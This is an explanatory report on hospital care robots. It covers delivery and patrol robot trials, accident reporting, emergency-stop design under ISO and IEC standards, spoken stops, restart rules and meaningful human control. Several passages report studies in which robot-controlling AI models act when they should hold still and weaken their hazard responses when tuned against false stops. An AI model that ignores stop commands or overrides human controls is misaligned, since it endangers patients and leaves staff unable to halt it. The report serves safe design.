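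A nuclear medicine ward in Munich tested a delivery robot called JEEVES. Patients, who stay isolated in their rooms for 48 hours after treatment, could use a phone app to order water, towels, cool packs or toothbrushes from the robot. Warmbein and Sehn (2025) evaluated the trial. Over seven months, researchers accompanied one nurse per shift for six shifts at a time and recorded 3,444 walks. Nurses and service staff also filled in 172 questionnaires about their workload.

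The app and the robot had no direct effect on walking distances or stress. The share of short walks rose somewhat over time, but too many other things changed for the researchers to say why. Stress was low throughout, with a median of 4 on a 20-point scale, so it had little room to fall. Nurses who walked more often tended to feel more interrupted and more stressed. Warmbein and Sehn also note that the technology replaced one task with another, because staff had to explain it to patients and set up the app for them.

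The manufacturer's operators were on the ward whenever JEEVES was, though in the last month they intervened only in emergencies. The ward was also unusually easy for a robot, with stable patients and few visitors, and fire doors kept JEEVES to one corridor. The trial therefore provides little evidence of how much attention such a robot would need from nurses on a busier ward with no operator nearby.

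Staff in the third trial were left more on their own. *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* (2025) describes a patrol robot that researchers from the company PAL Robotics and the Spanish research institute IIIA-CSIC developed over eight months with the staff of a care centre near Barcelona, and then tested there for two months. The robot drove around a ward for older patients with bone and joint problems, looked into rooms that staff had selected, and sent an alarm with a picture to their phones if it saw someone on the floor. For some vulnerable patients, it could also report a closed door or a person out of bed. Thirty-one nurses and nursing assistants took part.

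The robot patrolled for 327.8 hours and inspected 7,656 rooms in 641 rounds. In that time, three patients fell, and the robot detected none of the falls because it was either idle or in another room. An average round covered 12 rooms in about half an hour, so the robot spent less than three minutes on each room, including travel, and it patrolled for less than seven hours a day. Even when it was on the ward at night, it was nearly always away from any given patient's room, though one enthusiastic user said, "We cannot be there all night, but the robot can".

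Most of the alerts staff received were false alarms. Staff had accepted this in advance, asking for a robot that reported too much rather than one that missed falls, as long as they could dismiss the alarms easily. They asked the app for an explanation after 12% of the alarms about the robot's own failures, which they had to act on, but after only 1% of the alarms about patients and doors. They used the emergency button mainly to free a stuck robot and rarely to stop it immediately.

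As staff gained experience with the robot, they also began to overestimate how well they understood it. Each week they rated their own understanding and answered six factual questions, such as how the robot detects a standing person. Before the training, the two scores roughly matched. By the tenth week, both had risen, but the self-ratings were significantly higher than the test scores. A ward could check for this overconfidence by asking staff when the robot would fail to raise an alarm. The researchers suspected a placebo effect, in which the robot's mere presence reassured staff and patients.

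### Accidents and near misses

Trials like these are a poor source of accident figures because they are small, the patients are often fitter than average, and researchers or operators usually stand nearby. Even if none of the 67 patients in Singapore had been harmed, the true rate of harm could still be as high as 4%, by the same calculation as for the leg lifts. The account of the tipping robot is a useful warning, but it comes from one nurse describing a test she carried out herself.

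Routine reports have a different weakness. Staff tend to file them only when something serious has happened. For example, between January 2009 and June 2012, the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, recorded 98 cases in which patients came to harm in connection with alarms. *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* lists 80 deaths, 13 cases of permanent loss of function and 5 of prolonged care, and says the true number may be up to ten times higher. Deaths make up about four in five of the recorded cases, probably because most of the milder ones never reached the Commission. Near misses would be even rarer in such records.

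Accidents with robots may be even harder to find, because the information is split between the hospital and the supplier. Suppose a visitor trips over a delivery robot in a corridor. The hospital might record a fall without mentioning the robot, while the supplier's log shows only that the robot stopped for a few seconds. This is a realistic danger, as some of the 12 nursing staff whom Ohneberg and Stöbich (2025) interviewed before the Munich trial saw the robot as a possible obstacle or fall risk. Suppliers can hold much of the data. Catholic Health Association's *Robots wheel their way into staff support roles at hospitals* describes a US hospital whose six delivery robots covered 5,500 miles in a year while their manufacturer, Aethon, monitored them remotely.

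Such distances would help calculate how often accidents happen, but only if somebody combined them with the hospital's own reports. For a robot that lifts patients, the number of lifts would matter more than the distance. Each report should also include where the responsible nurse was, how she found out about the problem and how long she took to reach the patient. If Sarah runs back in time to catch Mr M.'s leg, there is no injury to report. Unless the ward also collects reports of near misses, nobody else will find out that she was in the next room.

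## Can staff stop a robot they are not standing next to?

Sarah could carry a button that halts the arm from the next room, and engineers know how to make such a button reliable. It would help only if she found out in time that something was wrong, and if stopping the arm was what Mr M. needed. If he cramps while the arm is holding his leg still after a lift, there is no movement to stop, and he needs somebody to lower the leg.

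### Six ways to stop a robot

For the last column of this table, we assume that the designers followed the usual safety rules, so that a fault stops the robot wherever possible.

| Means | Who can use it | From where | If the signal fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Button on the robot | Anyone who can reach it | Within arm's reach | A broken wire stops the robot |
| Hold-to-run switch | The person pressing it | As far as its cable or radio reaches | The robot stops, as if the person had let go |
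| Wireless button | Whoever carries it | Within radio range | The robot stops by itself after a short delay |
| App or control room | Staff or suppliers with access | Anywhere with a network connection | The command does not arrive, and the robot may carry on |
| Spoken "stop" | Anyone the microphone picks up | Usually the same room | A robot that recognises the word itself still stops; one that needs the network does not |
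| Protective stop | Nobody, because sensors trigger it | On the robot | A sensor fault stops the robot |

Madi and colleagues report that 14 of the 15 nurses who rated PfleKoRo's requirements strongly agreed that an emergency stop must be easy to reach. But the nurses wanted the trolley at the foot of the bed or opposite them, so if the button is on the trolley, Sarah may have to lean across the patient to press it. An emergency stop can also be a wire, rope, bar, handle or foot pedal, according to ANSI, the American standards organisation. Sarah and many patients could reach a cord along both sides of the bed, though some patients might mistake it for the nurse call.

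PfleKoRo's nurses had no clear preference between a hand switch and a foot switch if the law required a hold-to-run control. Sarah has both hands on the wound, so only a pedal would suit her. The arm could then lift or lower the leg only while she stood there. Once the leg was up, she could take her foot off the pedal and walk away while the arm held still.

*Safety of machinery* (IEC, 2025), a draft standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission, distinguishes between active and passive stops for wireless buttons. In an active stop the button sends a stop signal, while in a passive stop the machine halts because it no longer receives a valid signal. This can happen when the button's battery is empty, its carrier has walked out of range or another device is interfering. The button therefore has to keep transmitting even when nobody presses it. The published edition (IEC, 2017)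 already separates emergency stops from automatic ones.

In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a passive stop on a two-legged robot in an industrial work cell. They cut the connection in four ways, from disconnecting an antenna to halting the safety controller, and tested each three times. The robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time, though twelve trials is a small sample.

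A passive stop also limits how far Sarah can go while the arm is moving, because the arm halts if she leaves radio range. A hospital could use this deliberately by restricting the range to the patient's room. For one button to cover the whole ward, its connection would have to survive the change from one radio cell to the next. *Design and Development of a Roaming Wireless Safety Emergency Stop* (Beuster, Cammin and colleagues, 2024) describes a portable button for factories that does this.

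With several robots on a ward, staff also need to know which one a button stops. If one button stops them all, Sarah doesn't have to choose in a hurry, but she could freeze a colleague's robot arm in the middle of a lift. Under the IEC draft, a command must affect only the intended machine, and a wireless emergency stop must not be the machine's only one, so the arm would still need its own button.

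An ordinary phone app usually lacks the constant exchange of signals that makes a passive stop possible. If the hospital's network fails, the robot may keep going even after someone presses stop on the screen. An app is still useful for less urgent stops, such as telling a delivery robot to wait outside a room. For industrial robots, the 2025 edition of the safety standard ISO 10218 adds a "normal stop" for routine use. The machine safety company IBF Solutions says one aim is to reduce misuse of the emergency stop. Care staff would probably also benefit from having a separate routine stop, since staff near Barcelona used the patrol robot's emergency button mainly to free it when it was stuck.

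The protective stop is the only one of the six that works before anyone has noticed a problem. But it responds to contact or exceeded limits, as Xiao and Cossovich point out, and cannot take account of what the user wants. For instance, PfleKoRo's planned stop for defensive movements would not help a patient who is in pain but lies still.

### What happens to the power

Cutting the power is the obvious way to stop a machine, but it is not always the safest. IEC 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, therefore distinguishes three stop categories, which the arm manufacturer Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* summarises in a short table. Applied to the two robots, they look like this:

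| Category | What the system does | Delivery robot | Arm holding a leg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cuts the power at once | Brakes or friction bring it to a halt | Brakes lock the joints; without brakes, arm and leg sink or fall |
| 1 | Stops the robot under control, then cuts the power | Slows down smoothly and stands without power | Stops gently, then brakes hold the leg at that height |
| 2 | Stops the robot under control and leaves the power on | Stands still and can move aside on command | Motors hold the leg and can lower it on command |

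A Category 0 stop has the advantage of not depending on the robot's software. In the reference design that Ding and colleagues use for comparison, two monitored switches cut the power, and either can do so if the other fails. Cutting the power to a walking robot is dangerous because the robot falls over. Its safe state is to stand and balance, which requires working motors and software. Ding and colleagues could assess everything up to the stop command with established methods, but they could not assign a failure rate to the standing and balancing that follows.

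A robot arm holding a patient's leg has part of the same problem. Brakes can keep the leg up without power, but only the motors or a person can lower it. IEC 60204-1 allows only categories 0 and 1 for an emergency stop, so the motors end up without power after Sarah presses the red button. *Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) used only these two categories in its collision tests on KUKA's LBR iiwa, an industrial arm related to PfleKoRo's. Before buying such an arm, a hospital should ask the supplier to show how one nurse can lower the leg after an emergency stop.

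### What an emergency stop must be able to do

The international standard for emergency stops is ISO's *Safety of machinery — Emergency stop function — Principles for design* (2015), usually known as ISO 13850. Its main requirements are as follows:

- A single human action triggers the stop, on a device that the person operates physically.
- The stop is available at all times and overrides every other function, but does not hinder protective functions such as the release of trapped people.
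- It ends hazardous movement without creating new hazards.
- Nobody has to consider the consequences before using it.
- It remains in force until a person resets it, and the reset does not start the machine.

A spoken "stop" does not count as an emergency stop under these rules, because the standard defines an emergency stop device as "manually actuated". A voice stop can be a valuable addition, especially for patients who cannot move their arms, but a supplier cannot offer it in place of a button.

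The fourth requirement is hard to meet for a robot that holds people. If Sarah knows that the button may leave Mr M.'s leg stuck in the air, she will hesitate and perhaps try to talk to the arm first. She will press the button sooner if it is easier to get the leg down afterwards.

ISO 13850 also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to other safeguards, never as a substitute. A manufacturer therefore cannot use the nurse's stop button as a reason to leave out a limit on the arm's force. This limit matters most when she is away, because it still works when she cannot press the button.

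### Why the stop should bypass the network and the language model

A stop command sent over the hospital network arrives late when the network is busy and not at all when it is down. The robot Välkky slowed down or stopped when it lost its signal. But a robot that needs the network only to understand speech could lose its connection and still finish its current movement, because a spoken "stop" would not reach the speech recognition software.

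Language models add a different weakness because, unlike a button, they have to infer what the speaker meant. If Sarah shouts "stop", a model could interpret the word as addressed to Mr M., who is reaching for his bandage.

Models that control movements directly do not reliably keep still either. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six trained vision-language-action models in situations where a robot should hold still, for instance because it had received no instruction. All six acted by default, and adding a sentence to the model's instructions did not change that. Putting a gate in front of the model worked for only some of the models, and the effect of extra training varied from one training run to the next. None of the three remedies stopped the robot from starting tasks that were impossible in the scene.

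A stop that only gives such a model a new instruction might therefore fail. The stop should act directly on the motor controller or the power supply, where the model's output cannot override it.

### How reliable is a spoken stop?

VoiceGuard uses a small detector that runs on a laptop at the wheelchair and listens for "stop" and "pause" at all times. It signals the arm's controller directly, bypassing the network, the language model and the checks that every other request must pass. Xiao and Cossovich tested it 20 times while the arm was approaching an object, and the arm halted every time. The median delay was 210 milliseconds, measured from the end of the word to the last movement of a joint.

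Sangchai and colleagues' arm took much longer, 1.41 seconds on average, although its stop word also bypasses the planning software. It first sends speech to an online transcription service, which probably accounts for much of the difference. An arm lifting at 5 centimetres per second moves another 6 centimetres in the extra 1.2 seconds, and a delivery robot travelling at 0.8 metres per second covers almost a metre.

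The robot halted in all 20 trials, but a test that small rules out only failure rates above roughly 14%. A detector that misses 14% of commands would still have about a 5% chance of 20 halts in a row (0.86²⁰). Xiao and Cossovich would need about 300 halts without a miss to show that the rate is below 1%, and about 3,000 to show that it is below 0.1%. Even then, the result would apply only to similar voices and rooms. Their speakers were members of the laboratory, and they were presumably neither frightened nor wearing masks.

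Safety engineers instead measure reliability as the number of dangerous failures per hour of operation. A dangerous failure is a fault that would prevent the stop from working when somebody needs it. The IEC draft requires at least "SIL 1" or a comparable level for a wireless stop. SIL 1 allows no more than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous operation. The wired emergency stop that Ding and colleagues cite as a reference has a rate of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or one in 136 million hours. Engineers calculate this rate from failure data for the parts. At that rate, about one in 15,500 such systems running continuously would fail dangerously each year.

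A failure rate per hour can't be compared directly with a failure rate per command, so suppose a ward needs to stop its robot once a week. A spoken stop would fail about seven times a year at a failure rate of 14% per command, or about once every two years at 1%. A wireless button at the SIL 1 limit would develop a dangerous fault about once in 11 years, and staff could find some of those faults by testing the button at the start of a shift. The true failure rate of VoiceGuard's stop may be far below 14%, but 20 trials are too few to show it.

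More trials would not completely close the gap between physical switches and spoken stops, because the two fail for different reasons. A switch wears out at a rate its manufacturer can measure, but a speech detector in perfect working order can still miss a patient with a weak voice every time, and that patient may be the one who most needs a spoken stop.

### How far the robot gets before it stops

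A fast detector shortens only one part of the delay. The distance a robot covers after something goes wrong is roughly

distance = speed × (noticing + speaking + detection) + speed² / (2 × braking).

Suppose a delivery robot is heading for a patient's drip stand at 0.8 metres per second. A nurse walking beside it needs 1.0 second to notice the danger and 0.5 seconds to say "stop". The robot detects the word in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1 metre per second squared. It covers 0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36 metres before it starts to brake and another 0.32 metres while braking, so it stops after about 1.7 metres.

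The nurse in the next room hears an alarm, works out what it means and presses a wireless button, which also takes her 0.5 seconds. The next table changes one or two of these assumed values at a time.

| Situation | Noticing | Detection | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse beside the robot, word recognised on the robot | 1 s | 0.2 s | 1.7 m |
| Nurse beside the robot, word recognised online | 1 s | 1.4 s | 2.6 m |
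| Nurse in the next room | 15 s | 0.2 s | 12.9 m |

In the last case, a detector with no delay would save only 16 centimetres out of almost 13 metres. Nearly all of that distance depends on how soon the nurse knows there is a problem. A hospital that wants to improve remote stopping should therefore spend on better alarms and views of the robot before paying for a faster button.

The leg-lifting arm is slower, but it is harder to stop from another room. It moves at 5 centimetres per second, so it travels about 9 centimetres before a nurse at the bedside has stopped it. A 30-centimetre lift takes six seconds. If Sarah is in the next room and needs 15 seconds to realise that something is wrong, the lift will be long over. A remote stop button is therefore almost useless during the lift, and while the arm holds the leg up, there is no movement to stop.

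Protective stops avoid the human delay but also need space. Ding and colleagues explain that standards for positioning safety sensors assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. Suppose a nurse walks at that speed towards the same delivery robot, which detects her within 0.1 seconds and brakes for 0.8 seconds. She covers 1.4 metres in that time and the robot covers 0.4, so its sensors have to detect her at least 1.8 metres away. If she comes out of a cubicle one metre in front of it, they will collide unless she stops too. Braking harder would shorten the distance but may tip a tall robot, as a nurse in Singapore found.

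Driving more slowly is the simplest remedy. At 0.4 metres per second, the robot in the first example would stop after 0.76 metres instead of 1.68. Buyers can also ask for a guaranteed maximum stopping distance. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the new edition of ISO 10218 includes functions that limit stopping time and stopping distance, which the 2011 edition lacked.

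### False stops

A detector that reacts to every "stop" also reacts to "stop scratching" and "we can stop the antibiotics". Xiao and Cossovich do not report how often ordinary conversation halted their robot arm. Requiring the robot's name first, as in "PfleKo, stop", would prevent most of these errors, but a frightened patient may not remember to say it. Sarah only has to repeat a wake phrase that the robot misses, but a missed "stop" can injure the patient, so engineers have good reason to make the stop detector trigger more easily than the wake-phrase detector.

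Steinberg and Gal (2026) advise against relying on a language model alone for safety decisions such as judging from context whether a stop is justified. In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots*, they simulated such decisions with four models and found that every set of written instructions that reduced false stops also weakened the models' responses to real hazards. They tested only instructions to the model, so a separate safety system that uses other sensors might do better.

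Anyone near the arm should be able to stop it, since the patient or a visitor may see the problem before Sarah does. If this causes one needless stop per shift, and each stop takes a minute of staff time, a ward with three shifts a day loses about 18 hours of working time a year. That loss is acceptable if it prevents even one broken bone. But the loss grows quickly if the stops become frequent, and staff who find them annoying may cover the microphone or switch off the detector. A ward should therefore count needless stops and find out what caused them.

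Delivery robots need a different balance because they pass hundreds of people, including children who may press the buttons. If ten people a day stop the robot needlessly and a nurse takes three minutes each time to walk over and restart it, the ward loses half an hour of nursing time a day. One solution is to separate pausing from emergency stopping. The robot could wait half a minute when a passer-by says "stop" and then continue if the way is clear, but if somebody presses the red button, it should stay put until a member of staff has checked it.

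All of this assumes that a needless stop is harmless, which is usually true for a delivery robot. But if a robot arm lets go of a person's leg whenever it stops, any word misheard as a command to stop can cause an injury. The designers need to settle what the arm does after a stop before they decide how readily it should stop.

### What should a stopped robot do?

A robot arm holding a leg must neither drop it nor trap it. Under PfleKoRo's list of requirements, the emergency stop must halt the arm immediately and must also return it to its starting position, which are hard to reconcile. The nurses showed no clear preference on whether the arm should return.

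If Mr M. has a cramp, he wants the arm to lower his leg as soon as possible. But if Sarah's hand or a pair of scissors is under his calf, the arm should freeze, because lowering the leg could injure him or Sarah. The arm's software is unlikely to detect which of these is happening.

One nurse suggested two emergency buttons, one to halt the arm and one to return it to its initial position. Sarah would then have to choose between them in a crisis, although under ISO 13850 nobody should have to think about the consequences before pressing an emergency stop. One red button that always freezes the arm, with a separate, ordinary control for lowering it, would be safer. She could hit the red button without thinking, then look at the leg and decide whether to lower the arm.

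The separate control is of no use if the emergency stop has cut the power to the motors. There are at least three ways round this:

- The lowering control gets its own safe circuit, which restores enough power for a slow downward movement while Sarah keeps it pressed.
- A mechanical release lets her guide the braked arm down by hand.
- She lifts the leg out of the arm and lays it on the bed herself.

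PfleKoRo's nurses particularly valued the last option. Thirteen of the 15 strongly agreed that staff must be able to detach the leg from the system at any time, and 93% wanted a quick way to separate the robot from the patient in an emergency. How easily this works depends on the part that touches the leg. Some nurses favoured slings and others an open shell. Sarah can lift a leg straight out of a shell, but she has to open a closed sling first and may not have a hand free to do it. However, a leg also slides out of a shell more easily when the patient moves. With any design, somebody has to support the leg before releasing it, so the release should need two deliberate movements and should never be possible from another room.

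The arm also has to cope with an empty battery. One nurse asked for a reserve so that she could still "let the leg down", but the list of requirements includes only that the battery must not restrict daily work. The reserve should be a separate requirement, because a flat battery has much the same effect as an emergency stop, except that staff don't choose when it happens. The arm could be designed to start a lift only if it has enough charge to hold the leg for the longest expected dressing change and then lower it.

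*ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping AI systems within safety rules while they operate, describes a more gradual stop. The system first slows down and continues its current action until it reaches a safe intermediate point, such as when the patient is back in a supported position. If no person takes over within a set time, the system makes a category 1 or 2 stop. It cuts the power immediately only if it has broken one of its basic safety limits.

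A gradual stop suits problems that develop slowly, such as a weak battery or lost contact with the nurse. Suppose Sarah's wireless button goes out of range while the arm is holding the leg. Freezing would change nothing, and lowering the leg with nobody watching could crush a hand or a drip line. It would be better for the arm to keep holding the leg, sound an alarm at the bedside and on the ward, and wait for a nurse. This is acceptable only for a minute or two, which is another reason for Sarah to lower the leg before she leaves. During a sudden problem, such as a patient pulling away, a gradual stop that finishes the current action could cause the injury it is supposed to prevent.

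Even a delivery robot cannot stop safely everywhere. It can block the way out if it halts in a fire exit, or delay a patient on the way to surgery if it halts in a lift. Stops are likely in lifts because the metal walls weaken radio signals, which can trigger a passive stop. A heavy robot with locked wheels is difficult to move, so staff need a way to release the brakes and push it aside, and they need to have tried it before an emergency.

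Designers can prevent some of these situations. They could make the robot enter a lift or go through a fire door only if the space beyond is free, and let it drive slowly to the next safe waiting place after an ordinary loss of contact. It should not drive on after an emergency stop, because somebody may have pressed the button to free a trapped foot. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), a draft standard, has separate sections on moving a robot in an emergency and on robots that use lifts.

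### Who may restart it?

Restarting needs stricter rules than stopping, because a person may still be in the robot's way. Under ISO 13850, somebody has to reset the emergency stop deliberately, and the robot may move only after a separate start command. In the test cell that Ding and colleagues built, a person had to confirm on a control panel after every stop, including the automatic ones. Under the IEC draft, a wireless control that loses contact must not set off hazardous movement just by reconnecting. Otherwise the arm could start moving when Sarah walks back into range, before she has seen the patient.

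Sangchai and colleagues' robot arm resumes moving when the user says "okay". That command may be practical for one engineer at a workbench, but people on a ward say "okay" every few minutes, and a nurse who asks a patient "Are you okay?" could restart the arm.

Only a qualified nurse at the bedside should be able to restart the leg-lifting arm, after checking the patient's leg, skin and position. The first movement after a stop should normally be downwards. The arm should display why it stopped, such as "button pressed" or "patient moved", because the nurse who restarts it may not be the one who ordered the lift. Neither the supplier nor a control room should be able to restart it remotely, since a camera may not show whether the patient's other foot is caught under the arm.

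A delivery robot can resume by itself after waiting for somebody to pass. Otherwise, staff would spend much of the day restarting it. After an emergency stop, a collision or a fall, a member of staff should inspect it on the spot. A porter or a cleaner can do this, since they can see as well as a nurse whether the corridor is clear, but the hospital needs to have shown them how to reset the robot and how to leave it switched off if something looks wrong.

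## What does meaningful human control require of a care robot?

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether the people around a machine have enough influence to answer for what it does. It comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. In a hospital, Sarah may have little influence over what happens to Mr M even if she has a reliable stop button, a clear display and sole authority to start the arm.

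In 2013 Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, argued that having a person somewhere in the process is not enough. Its example was someone who presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information (Ficuciello, Tamburrini and colleagues, *Autonomy in surgical robots and its meaningful human control*, 2019). Politicians took up the phrase "meaningful human control", and in 2018 the European Parliament passed a resolution calling for a ban on autonomous weapons without it (Hille, Hummel and Braun, *Outgrowing the infancy?*, 2023). But nobody had worked out in detail what the phrase meant, so lawmakers and engineers could not derive rules from it.

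### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) proposes an answer that starts from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia may see that he ought to go out and help somebody in the street but be unable to, so his behaviour doesn't respond to his reasons. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot blame the coin, because they chose to rely on it.

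Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a robot as part of the process through which people act. They turn Fischer and Ravizza's two requirements into conditions for the whole system of robot, people and procedures:

- Tracking means that the system responds to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the situation, and to the facts on which those reasons depend.
- Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justifiably hold them responsible.

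Whether a system tracks a reason depends on what it would do if circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with software that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers only because most of the wolves stood in snow, and it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. A robot arm lifting a patient's leg could go wrong in the same way if it stopped whenever the force on the leg jumped. This would usually look like a response to pain, because patients in pain tend to pull away. But if a patient in pain lay still, the arm would keep lifting, because it responds only to force.

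The definition leaves open whose reasons count. They may be the operator's, but also those of designers or legislators. A system can therefore meet both conditions and still do wrong. If a care home manager has robots get residents up at five in the morning to suit the shift plan, the robots are tracking the manager's reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this and describe meaningful human control as necessary but not sufficient for a good system.

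### Pressing a button and being elsewhere

Someone who presses a button can still lack meaningful control. The button may not affect the part of the process that matters most, or the person may have too little information, too little time or a mistaken idea of what the machine can do. Sarah would lack meaningful control if she said "yes" to a fortieth confirmation without listening, because she would start the lift without judging whether it should happen.

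Scholars in the weapons debate disagreed about whether an absent person can have control. Peter Asaro, a critic of autonomous weapons, argued that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thought commanders could keep control without an operator at that point if they followed NATO's procedures for choosing targets. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda in principle, because they think control in the moral sense does not require being close in space or time. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough. A general would have to understand the weapon's limits, the surroundings, the training of the staff and whether anyone could switch the weapon off immediately, and few generals could be expected to understand all of this.

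An absent person's control depends on earlier decisions. A drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the moment of the crash, but is responsible because of the earlier choice to drink. Pilots similarly have a duty to check before takeoff that the aircraft will let them do what they may have to do later. Sarah must likewise check before the lift that she can free the leg from the robot arm and that somebody can take over if she has to go. The supplier must also design the arm so that she can check these things without an engineer.

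The same person must have both kinds of understanding. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits but consider its use the commanders' responsibility, and commanders who accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. They all mean well, but none of them meets the tracing condition. The same could happen if PfleKoRo's engineers knew that the arm cannot detect pain but assumed that a nurse would always be watching, while the nurse assumed that the arm would detect it.

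### How the idea reached health care

Ficuciello and colleagues applied meaningful human control to surgical robots. They asked what a surgeon needs at each level of Yang and colleagues' scale of medical autonomy. Most of their answers also apply to the leg lift.

| Level | Surgical robot | What the surgeon needs | Counterpart in the leg lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Copies the surgeon's hand movements and filters out tremor | Nothing extra, since the surgeon directs every movement | Sarah steers the arm herself |
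| 1 | Resists movements into forbidden areas | Time to judge the correction and a way to override it | The arm resists when she pushes the leg too high |
| 2 | Carries out a task that the surgeon has chosen | A view of the work and a way to take over promptly | The arm lifts when she says "Lift leg" |
| 3 | Proposes a plan | An understanding of why the robot proposes it, and time to compare alternatives | The arm offers her several ways to hold the leg |

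Two robots at the same level can need different amounts of attention. ROBODOC and STAR are both at level 2, but ROBODOC mills bone, which is rigid and easy to measure. STAR, which has stitched the intestine of an anaesthetised pig, works on soft tissue that moves with breathing and blood flow, so a surgeon would have to check it more often. A robot handling the leg of a man who is awake and may cramp would need checking about as often as STAR, rather than as rarely as ROBODOC. But a surgeon supervising STAR has no other patient to look after at the same time.

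Ficuciello and colleagues also consider giving up human control in rare emergencies. If an aneurysm bursts, a robot might one day stop the bleeding faster than a surgeon could approve the plan. Care robots already act without approval in a more limited way when they make a protective stop, which nobody would want to confirm first. This exception is easy to accept because the stop only ends a movement. It would be much harder to justify letting a robot arm decide by itself to move a patient.

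Little has been written about meaningful human control of healthcare robots outside surgery. *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?* (2023), a review by Hille, Hummel and Braun, covers 42 publications from 2016 to 2021. Of these, 28 have no more than one or two paragraphs on the concept, and only eight mention tracking or tracing. The reviewers counted 25 mentions of clinicians as the people in control and five of patients. Their examples include COVID-19 diagnosis, triage, decision support and surgery, and the one closest to a ward robot is a healthcare drone.

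Later work has done little to change this. Ficuciello, Hamedani and Tamburrini (2024) returned to the subject in *Meaningful human control of increasingly autonomous robots for surgery*, and *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* deals with AI-assisted care in general. The limb-holding robot that Grubert and colleagues describe comes closest to Sarah's. They use "situated human control" to mean a person's ability to understand, shape, authorise and interrupt what a robot does, where and when it happens.

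The most practical version so far was not written for hospitals at all. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, started from tracking and tracing and developed four properties that designers can work towards, which they illustrated with self-driving cars and automated hiring. Applied to the leg lift, they look like this:

1. The hospital and the supplier define where the robot can work and also where it ought to. The arm can lift the leg of a dying patient, but PfleKoRo's participants would not use it for that.
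2. People and machine have compatible pictures of the task and of each other's limits. The arm must not assume that Sarah is present when she has left, and she must not assume that it notices pain.
3. The people responsible have the authority and the ability to control the system.
4. Each decision with moral weight leads to a person who knew they were responsible for it, and people can later find the decisions behind any outcome.

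The fourth property conflicts with PfleKoRo's deletion of live data. If Mr M. finds a bruise the next day, nobody can determine whether Sarah or the arm set the height. A short log of orders, confirmations and stops would largely solve this problem without storing any pictures of him.

### Three cases

When the arm lifts Mr M.'s leg with Sarah at the bedside, she knows why the leg is raised and can lower it if he winces. The arm has no information about the purpose of the lift or whether it hurts, but nurse and arm together can respond to both. The tracking condition is therefore met as long as Sarah looks up from the wound often enough.

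The tracing condition can fail even when a nurse is standing beside the robot. An agency nurse who has seen one demonstration may know that she is responsible for Mr M. but wrongly believe that the robot arm reacts to pain. A short training session would restore the condition if it covers what the arm cannot detect and lets her practise freeing a patient's leg from the arm by hand. Mr M. should get the same information, because he is the first to know when something hurts.

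Now a colleague calls Sarah away while the arm is holding up Mr M.'s leg. Tracking fails as soon as she leaves, because the leg was raised so that she could treat the wound, and the arm keeps holding it up after she stops. The arm would also keep holding if Mr M. got a cramp.

Who is responsible depends on why the nurse left. If she could have lowered the leg first and didn't bother, responsibility is traced to that decision. If the patient next door was choking, she had no good option. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a thought experiment in which a captain makes a man called Jim choose one prisoner to be shot, or else all of them will die. The philosopher Frances Kamm traces responsibility to the captain, because he set up the choice. On a ward, it might be traced to the manager who assigned one nurse and a robot to a shift that needed two nurses.

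A camera and a remote button would give Sarah more information, but she still could not support the leg from a distance. To restore tracking, someone has to be at the bedside, or the leg has to be back on the mattress before she leaves. Grubert and colleagues' idea of time-limited approval would help as a backstop. If Sarah's approval expired after two minutes without any sign of her, the arm could call for staff before everyone forgot the leg.

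A nurse sends a delivery robot to the laboratory with a blood sample at night, and nobody sees it for ten minutes. Meaningful control is still easier to achieve here than in the lift, because the relevant reasons are few and mostly predictable. The sample should arrive on time, and the robot should not hit anyone, wake patients or get in the way of an emergency.

Staff and engineers can prepare for these reasons, partly by changing the robot's surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that cannot deal safely with cyclists. A hospital could likewise choose a night route for it that avoids the dementia ward and the corridor to intensive care.

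Tracing is likely to fail at night, because the nurse thinks of the robot as the technicians' job and the technicians have gone home. Staff in the supplier's control room may see that the robot is standing still, but not that it is blocking a bed. The remedy is to name one person on each night shift who has practised moving the robot by hand, receives a message when a delivery is late and is allowed to take the robot out of service. That person can be two floors away and busy with something else, as long as they can reach the robot before a delay matters.

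### Is the standard too vague to test?

Critics of meaningful human control say it is ill-defined and gives engineers little guidance. Sympathetic readers also find gaps in the account. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) tries to resolve an ambiguity in it before it is applied further. Hille and colleagues warn of a "labelling gap", in which the label "meaningful human control" seems to justify a system without anyone asking whether its use is right.

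Researchers can test tracking by changing one thing and checking whether the response changes as it should. For example, they could have the arm lift an actor's leg 40 times, with the actor showing pain but not moving in 20 lifts chosen at random. If the nurse and arm stop the lift in 18 of those 20 and in 2 of the others, the difference is 80 percentage points. If they stop 18 of each, the difference is zero and they are not tracking pain, even though they caught just as many painful lifts. Running the test with the nurse in the room and then next door would show how much the tracking depends on her.

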